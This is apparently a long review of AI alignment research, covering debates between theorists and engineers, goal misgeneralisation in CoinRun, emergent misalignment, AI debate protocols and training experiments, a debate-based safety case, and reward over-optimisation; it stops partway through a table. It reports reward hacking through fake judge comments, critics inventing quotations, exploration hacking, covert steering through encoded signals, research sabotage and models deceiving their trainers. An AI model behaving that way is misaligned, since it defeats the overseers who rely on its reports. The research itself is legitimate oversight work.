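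The second premise is close to a point of logic, as with the warehouse robot that could have learned either to follow the lamp or to go north. People disagree about how often training would produce an unintended goal. Shah saw a fair chance that AI systems would end up with goals good enough to avoid catastrophe even without much alignment effort. Pessimists often cite evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano answered that developers can shape training deliberately, which makes animal breeding a better analogy. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least within the present range of human ability. A theorist's reply, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, objects that these people might learn to game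 the breeders' tests.

The third premise is the most disputed. MIRI's Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent.

The *Critical review* describes how progress could be continuous and still leave little time for trial and error. Suppose that capability x grows at the rate ax², because better AI speeds up AI research. The time left before x becomes infinite is then 1/(ax). Now suppose developers find a method of self-improvement for which a is ten times larger, and they switch to it when it matches the old method's capability. Capability does not jump at the switch, but it starts growing ten times as fast, so if ten years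 were left, only one now remains. The numbers are invented, and the switch may never happen.

Christiano accepts the fourth premise, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He complains that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it in time, and that researchers will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions.

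The strength of the evidence from present models depends mostly on how often methods that will eventually fail show symptoms earlier. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of failing at high capability, and that sound methods never show symptoms. If 70% of the methods that will fail show symptoms in weaker systems, seeing none lowers the chance of failure to 23%. If only 10% do, seeing none lowers it only to 47%. Nobody can measure this rate directly yet, but theorists suspect that it is low and engineers suspect that it is high.

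Even if the theorists are right about this, theory might do no better. The *Critical review* divides the field into "Prosers", who favour experiments, and "Poets", who hope to solve problems on paper before they appear in existing systems. In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky rejected the label "Poet". He expects paper solutions to fail too, and he wants humanity to back off and augment its own intelligence before going any further.

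### The engineers' argument

The engineers' charge against theory has two premises.

1. An abstract idea that has never made a risky prediction may be too vague to make one.
2. The theorists' picture of an agent, which has a fixed goal and searches for the best way to reach it, is older than modern language models and may not describe them.

Their conclusion is that theory without experimental feedback tends to drift away from real systems, and that its forecasts deserve little confidence.

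In the exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky include, Ngo pressed the first point by asking what the theory of consequentialism (here, the theory of systems that choose actions by their expected results) had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky said the request confused two kinds of idea. People are right, he argued, to trust both Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, and probability theory, which has led to no comparable discovery. Ngo replied that everyone can see how to apply calculus to moving bodies, but he could not tell from outside how to apply Yudkowsky's abstraction or the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He said advance predictions would help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". The request seems fair, since Yudkowsky was using the idea to forecast how trained systems will behave.

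Yudkowsky in turn accused the optimists of being vague when they talk of an AGI that "just helps humans". He said they imagine it designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He argued that if they had to describe one concrete system, they would see that it cannot be both that powerful and that safe. Running experiments does not prevent this vagueness, because an engineer can be just as vague about the future system to which a result is supposed to apply.

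The second premise is partly right. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and said this was very unlike how natural selection built humans. Altair's anonymous critic pointed out that researchers can already test theories of agency on language models. For example, they could check whether a model revises its beliefs as a logical inductor would, but very few have tried such tests.

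Doubts about the theorists' picture of an agent do not mean that experiments can do without theory. The *Critical review* points out that nobody knows which properties of the data and the training score make a network generalise well, so an experimenter has no principled way to tell how far a result extends. The review also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that a factor overlooked by a rocket's designers is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel, so doubts about the theorists' picture are not a reason to feel safe.

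### Steinhardt's three sources of evidence

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisors in the 2016 review, gave weight to both arguments in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from early 2022. Under the view he calls Engineering, researchers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or will probably get worse. Under the Philosophy view, they start from very advanced systems and reason about them abstractly, without knowing many details. He admits that the Philosophy view often sounds more like science fiction than computer science. Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, and he put the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%.

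Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* draws on an idea from physics, that a large quantity of something can behave quite unlike a small one. It calls such changes "emergence" and argues that AI has a history of them. For example, researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers could store enough data. This history suggests that larger models will differ from present ones in ways that experiments on present ones do not reveal.

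In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) proposes two sources of evidence besides present models: humans and thought experiments. Humans are the only general intelligence that anyone can observe. They can learn from a few examples and plan years ahead, and future systems may acquire the same abilities. But networks learn from far more data and did not evolve, so the comparison can also lead people to expect human motives where there are none. Thought experiments, particularly about ideal agents that pursue a goal as well as possible, can reveal dangers that have not yet emerged and that measurements on present models would miss. But they leave out most of the details that those measurements capture, and they mislead if real systems do not resemble the ideal.

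Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers by default base their forecasts about 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy, and he recommended a split closer to even. A reader objected that all his examples of sudden change came from engineering, and that none showed philosophers predicting such changes better than engineers. Steinhardt answered that each view has strengths and limits. The objection is still reasonable, because thought experiments may be an even worse guide to future systems than present models are. Another essay in the series argues that empirical findings carry over to larger systems surprisingly often.

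### Where the effort should go

In an online discussion in 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, whether measured by hours or by credit for the result. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, she noted, was her husband. She also found much empirical work disappointing, partly because the researchers did not share her view of the problem and so studied difficulties she considered less central.

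Another participant replied that five years of empirical alignment research had made AI more capable with almost no progress on alignment, whereas theorists had established that there was a problem. Cotra answered that finding a problem and solving it are different achievements. She compared the early theorists to founders who own about 10% of a company once it has grown large. She considered later mathematics such as logical induction much less valuable than the original arguments for taking the risk seriously. She thought even a dull paper about AI systems that criticise each other's answers could be useful, because it lets a laboratory practise a technique it will need later.

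The worry about capabilities persists. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that "pragmatic alignment" research helped the three leading AGI companies advance quickly in the name of safety. If so, some experiments did harm even though they taught researchers something, and Cotra's argument about practice does not address that harm.

In 2023 David Manheim defended mathematical work on grounds that Cotra could largely accept. He pointed out that many current experiments investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. He also argued that techniques good enough for early AGI might control it for a decade or two before failing on far more intelligent systems, and that this would give mathematics time to mature. He saw little competition for resources between mathematical and experimental work, because safety research on language models was not badly short of money and mathematicians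 are less suited to running experiments.

Manheim's historical point shows that theorists chose good problems in the past, but further theorems may be less useful. He also considered mathematics unlikely to make AI more capable. One commenter was less sure, and had kept several ideas private for more than a year for fear that they would make AI more capable.

In December 2024 John Wentworth made a much harsher case in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this to a selection process. In his example, Alice spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that would expose a lie. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy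 work. Bob works on an easier topic, produces something tangible and keeps his funding. After enough repetitions, most of the field consists of people like Bob, whether or not his topic matters.

Wentworth adds that newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and find reasons for doing so afterwards. He argues that selection happens at companies too, since a chief executive who wants to win a race will adopt whichever account of AI risk seems to permit racing. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a largely separate community.

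A later reviewer gave the essay a negative score and said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, because a problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor use of a career, however important it is. The reviewer also said that most work in any field is poor, and that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised called blanket dismissals of mainstream work "silly". A second reviewer found many parts of the essay insightful.

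Wentworth assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, and he grants that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The model is still plausible, and Christiano, who disagrees with the pessimists about much else, had already written in 2022 that people drift towards tractable research without being too picky about what it helps with. Selection should affect theorists as well, because a mathematician who can prove small lemmas also has tangible output and may go on proving them for years.

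### The learned-goal argument and the CoinRun agent

One of the theorists' arguments led to a prediction that experimenters could test. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued that a trained system may acquire a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. On a varied task, a network that itself searches for good plans may score better than one with fixed responses. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimisation. Such a network ranks plans by some standard, but training scores only its behaviour, so any standard that produces the right behaviour during training will do. Outside training, the network may competently pursue the wrong goal. In the worst case, it understands that it is in training and behaves well only until it is free to pursue its own goal.

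*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested part of the argument in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the end competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

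The researchers distinguished this from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agent could still avoid monsters in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. The distinction depends on what the designers wanted. Another agent in the study, which learned to find its way through mazes, preferred gems to lines, and this counted as a failure only if the designers had meant it to collect lines.

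Two later studies repeated the experiment. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the same number of levels for the same time collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the failure and found a simple remedy. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were placed.

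These results partly support both camps. The theorists had said that good performance in training could hide a wrong goal, and the CoinRun agent learned one. But a simple habit of running right would look the same as searching for plans, so the experiments don't test the claim about learned planners. The engineers found the fault in a harmless system and fixed it with little effort. They could do so because they already knew to vary the coin's position, whereas a company training an AI to run an office would not have a list of all the accidental regularities in its data.

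Work on language models has since produced stranger cases. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Varying the data would not have been an obvious precaution, because nobody had a clear reason to expect training on insecure code to change the model's answers on other subjects. However, the researchers found the problem by experimenting on a model that was already on the market.

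### How the forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky's record of predictions is mixed. Years earlier he had argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued was possible. But he had expected AI to improve rapidly by rewriting itself, and he later admitted he had missed how much scale could achieve first, in what he called "a more boring way". Christiano adds that Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, which looks wrong so far. He also lost a bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, though that has little bearing on AI.

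The conversations themselves settled little. In October 2021 Yudkowsky counted one news item as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view that AI progress is smooth. Two weeks later, in the same MIRI transcript, he thought that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games very quickly, might refute that view outright. He judged both cases after the event, so neither is much of a test. He also suspected that adding layers to models like GPT-3 would not be enough to produce AGI. Developers have since combined larger models with extensive reinforcement learning, so that forecast has not been cleanly tested either.

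Among the more hopeful forecasts, Ngo's description of language models as good reasoners with little agency fitted GPT-3 better than it fits the agents companies sell now. Christiano expected AI to help with research in small ways well before it could double the pace of progress, and it has. He also rejected Yudkowsky's argument that many AI problems would not show up in advance, and said researchers could study AI systems that change their behaviour to look aligned. He was right on this point, as experimenters have since observed language models deceiving the people who train or test them.

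No result so far bears directly on the sharp left turn, or on Christiano's hope that alignment will survive if training continues while a system's intelligence grows. Researchers could run a partial test by settling on a method using one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next two or three, and publishing how often it still works and whether any warning signs preceded the failures. This would give a first estimate of how often methods that will eventually fail show early signs of it, though only for systems weak enough to test safely.

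## AI debate: proofs and experiments in alternation

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people or weaker systems supervise AI whose work they cannot check directly. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy. Readers who do not understand the science behind the report cannot tell whether it is right, so they cannot reward the AI for getting it right. Debate is one proposed solution, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a less capable judge and each tries to expose the other's mistakes.

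Theorists and experimenters have worked on debate since 2018, and each group has run into problems that the other then took up. The groups overlap a good deal. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, co-wrote the original proposal, several of the later proofs and a plan for using debate in practice.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. After enough training of this kind, developers can ask the system for its answer without running a debate.

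Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one of the enormous number of possible lines of argument. But a strong debater who had a better objection would have used it, so this exchange is also evidence about the arguments that both sides left out. All this depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it.

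To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI supplies a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. If a second AI argues against the first, the program can settle whether one debater has a claim that survives every reply the other could make, and each extra turn adds another layer of replies. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters with enough turns can lead the program to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer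 than the age of the universe.

Counting primes shows how debate works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. Bob asks how many are below 500. If she correctly answers 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half. There are only 73, so Bob picks that half. Each further question halves the range, and after about ten of them a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime and sees that Alice is wrong. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the procedure takes about 330 questions, although no computer could go through all those numbers.

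It works only if Bob can tell which half contains the lie. The proof assumes he can, because it sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said only experiments could show whether debate works with human judges.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing real pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The debaters chose pixels by searching ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, and were not trained.

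| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins when the liar may change claims | Honest wins when the liar must commit to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy was highest when the liar had to commit to one false digit, but the judge then chose between only two digits, compared with ten when it saw random pixels. The liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed, which partly offsets the judge's easier choice. When the liar could change claims, the judge again chose among ten digits, and debate still raised its accuracy by 11.5 and 15 percentage points. The honest debater therefore had an advantage, but in a setting where nobody could lie about the evidence itself.

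### What people found when they debated

Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so in 2019 an OpenAI team tried out the rules on people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say in *Writeup* that the aim was to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts.

The tests exposed loopholes, some of which could be fixed. One let a dishonest debater use an ambiguous term and decide later what it had meant. To close it, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what was argued afterward, so it can't adjust its definition to suit. This fix also strengthened the theory, because cross-examination lets perfect debaters settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably larger.

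In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. Bob has to pick a step at random, so the judge finds the flaw 1% of the time and Alice wins the other 99%. She would win every time with a sound argument for a true conclusion, so honesty raises her chance of winning by only one percentage point. A judge who slightly prefers the false answer could easily cancel that out. Repeating the debate helps slowly, and it would take 459 debates to find the flaw with 99% probability. The judge also cannot side with Bob whenever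 he insists that there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

Prime numbers again provide a real example. Both debaters can quickly test that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice can claim that the product is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but Bob cannot say which. The 2018 theorem is still true, but the human debates drew attention to its reliance on an assumption that real debaters do not satisfy.

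### Two repairs from the theorists

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. One debater, Alice, must write out her whole computation in steps small enough for a person to judge each one. The other, Bob, works through the steps himself and stops her at the first one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs very little human input.

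Under these rules Alice can't rely on assertions about ranges. She would have to write out a division for every possible factor, which she could never finish. But an honest debater has to write everything out too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI can be impossibly long at the level of detail a human judge needs. The paper concludes that debaters need some way to explore a small part of the long version, which the 2018 rules allowed.

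*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol, first published in 2025, that is meant to allow this without letting obfuscation back in. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
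3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the main claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she named the direction of his error correctly and loses if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it with higher stakes.
5. When the claims are small enough, a human judges the last one. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between that judgement and Bob's probability.

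Under these rules, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw as long as he is honest about his uncertainty. In the 100-step example, he can say that the conclusion is certainly false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. These statements are consistent, so Alice can only challenge an individual step. Suppose she says that 99% is too low. If the step is right, as it is 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01, and if it is the flawed one, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, whereas the same argument won 99% of the time under the earlier rules.

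The same rules also put an honest Alice at a disadvantage. If all 100 steps are right, Bob can lie by giving exactly the same probabilities, and she gains only 0.01 by correcting one of them. The theorem therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can change its conclusion with probability at most ρε. For the 100-step chain, ρ is 100 because one wrong step overturns the conclusion.

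Many arguments from evidence are much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn it, Bob must cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. He must therefore misstate the probability of some favourable study by at least 0.25, and an honest Alice can gain that much by pointing to that study. Here ρ is 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so instability makes debate less useful but not unsafe.

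The proof has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so any single verdict could be wrong. Bob's computation may have to grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so debaters would have to cover a hundred steps over several rounds of a few subclaims each. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with an algorithm that nobody can run, because every step requires the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find him is an open question. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

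### Debates with language models, 2022 to 2024

Alicia Parrish and colleagues began testing debates about written texts in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human debaters read a passage and could quote from it, while the judges saw only the arguments and the quotations. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the passage and the other defended a wrong one. The judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

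The next year Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges again could not see the passage. With debate, weaker language models judged correctly 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without it. Judges became more accurate when debaters were trained or selected to be more persuasive, even though persuasiveness could also help liars.

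Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information and was merely a weaker model, the results were mixed.

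This is a serious restriction. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested giving debaters extra information as a stand-in for superior ability, since no system was yet much better than people at most tasks. The stand-in seems to make debate look better than it is, perhaps because a judge can rely on a quotation much as the MNIST judge could rely on a pixel. A superhuman AI's reasoning would contain little that a judge could rely on in this way.

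These studies are dated, since far stronger models have replaced the ones they used. Most of their debaters were also not trained to debate through reinforcement learning, whereas the theorems are about debaters who are very good at the game. As an exception, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models on debates against themselves and found that this made the judge more accurate.

### Training with debate in 2026

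Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger training experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their team includes Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author of the prover-estimator paper. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

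They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the right answers but used them only for measurement. In the baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether to accept the solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

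In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

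The two-point gain is small, and the stable accuracy probably matters more. On a real task without known answers, developers could not tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop it.

The experiment also revealed problems that the theorems do not cover. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long ones. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, though this also prevents critics from explaining subtle errors properly. They think that training with debate will teach models to hack the judge unless there is a restriction like this.

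When the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, critics bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the ordinary judge. However, the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, which is not the behaviour the theory leads one to hope for. Rewards also overrode instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems properly, and a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them.

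Other recent results make it harder to say when debate works. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier mathematics, raised accuracy but also taught critics to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. They found that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a fixed gap in skill, but that this chance fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger.

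Most of these experiments use AI judges because human time is expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that such experiments may underestimate how well debate works, because people may benefit from debates in ways that weak models do not. But developers would also need AI judges for most debates in training, so the same limitation would make the method hard to use cheaply.

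None of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described its use with language models as an open question, and no test seems to have appeared since.

### A safety case that needs both

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how proofs about debate and experiments on real systems could together support a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system in this sketch is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

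One copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It gets perhaps 12 hours for a task that would take a person one or two weeks and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The setting is meant to be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues' argument then depends on four claims.

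| Claim | What supports it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | Neither proof nor experiment | Evidence that the models are not avoiding good strategies |
| Debaters who play that well are wrong in only a small share of cases | Proof | Evidence that real arguments are stable and human judgements good enough |
| The share of errors stays small in use, because training continues | Proof, if the reward stays accurate | Evidence that it does |
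| So small a share of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Reasoning about the setting | Tests of its security and of the harm that errors can do |

The claim about best play is the weakest. A model might avoid certain winning arguments during training to prevent them from being reinforced, for instance to keep people from learning of them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule this out, though they list some ideas. One is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that she had not been avoiding winning arguments during training.

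The claim backed by a theorem has also had problems. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before that work was published, and the earlier preprint turned out to contain the faulty definition of stability. Experimenters still have to find out how many research questions have stable arguments, which the corrected theorem does not establish. They would also have to show that people judge the final small claims reliably, and existing experiments on this mostly cover mathematics and reading comprehension.

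Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind today. They use the sketch as a research agenda, treating each missing piece of support as a problem for theorists or experimenters. The institute has since set up a fund, the Alignment Project, for outside work on such problems. They also suggest combining the argument with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings, so that the safety case does not depend on a single argument.

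### The theory papers of autumn 2026

In September, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for its own purpose. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the correct answer is yes. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with true evidence that also suggests neglect.

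Their mathematical version uses a form of doubly efficient debate with random steps. Alice reports the probability of each next step, and Bob and the judge have to tolerate small inaccuracies because they can only estimate the true value from samples. Alice can therefore encode a secret yes or no by shifting all her reports slightly up or down. If the shift is below 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and rises with the sensitivity of the computation, her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of rounds, until the secret is fully revealed. With d at 150, the shift is limited to 1/2,400, and at that size the product reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. The guaranteed leak in a short debate is therefore tiny, although a cleverer debater might convey more.

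As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a window of recent rounds. A window of slightly more than 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift close to the limit, but it gives the judge more work. A debater who reversed the shift in a prearranged pattern would presumably escape detection, because her errors would average out. The result matters for the institute's safety case because an AI that gives only correct answers could still steer the developers who read them.

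*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a replacement for prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges the last claim.

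In the drug studies example, Bob picks at random one of the studies that Alice calls favourable. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies must be misreported, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one. He doesn't need to know which studies are bad or state any probabilities. If every claim rests on 99 others in the same way, and the debate goes down three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. One debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so 293 debates have at least a 99% chance of catching it.

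The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every individual question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn how humans judge only by asking them. For the tree of studies, a method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgements. Theorists who want debate to cover more fragile arguments will therefore have to change the assumption about what a protocol can know of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check long mathematical proofs and keeping debate for less exact claims.

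Theory is now well ahead of testing on the rules of debate. The 2026 training experiments used one solution, one critique and at most one reply, while the newer protocols break a question down over many rounds. Researchers could begin to catch up without training any debaters by collecting a few hundred real arguments, such as literature reviews and assessments of computer code, splitting each into subclaims and calculating how sensitive its conclusion is. The new guarantee covers much of what people want to ask if most of these arguments resemble the drug studies, but very little if most resemble the 100-step chain.

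Experimenters are ahead of theorists in studying judges. The proofs assume that a human gives the right answer to any sufficiently small question, but the AI judges at Google DeepMind were swayed by long critiques and invented quotations. Some theorists have started to work on this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much human judgement a debate requires, and Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They think a varied jury might reduce the risk, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* already tests AI juries that differ in size, variety and voting rule.

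## Reward over-optimisation: theorems and measurements of one failure

In the debate experiment at Google DeepMind, the baseline model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can happen whenever developers train a system on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case at OpenAI in 2016. An agent in a boat-racing game scored points for picking up bonus items, so it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the course.

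Theorists and experimenters have both studied reward over-optimisation, and they cite each other's papers often enough to show which ideas one group took from the other.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, the lead author on logical induction, distinguished four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise all four.

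| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
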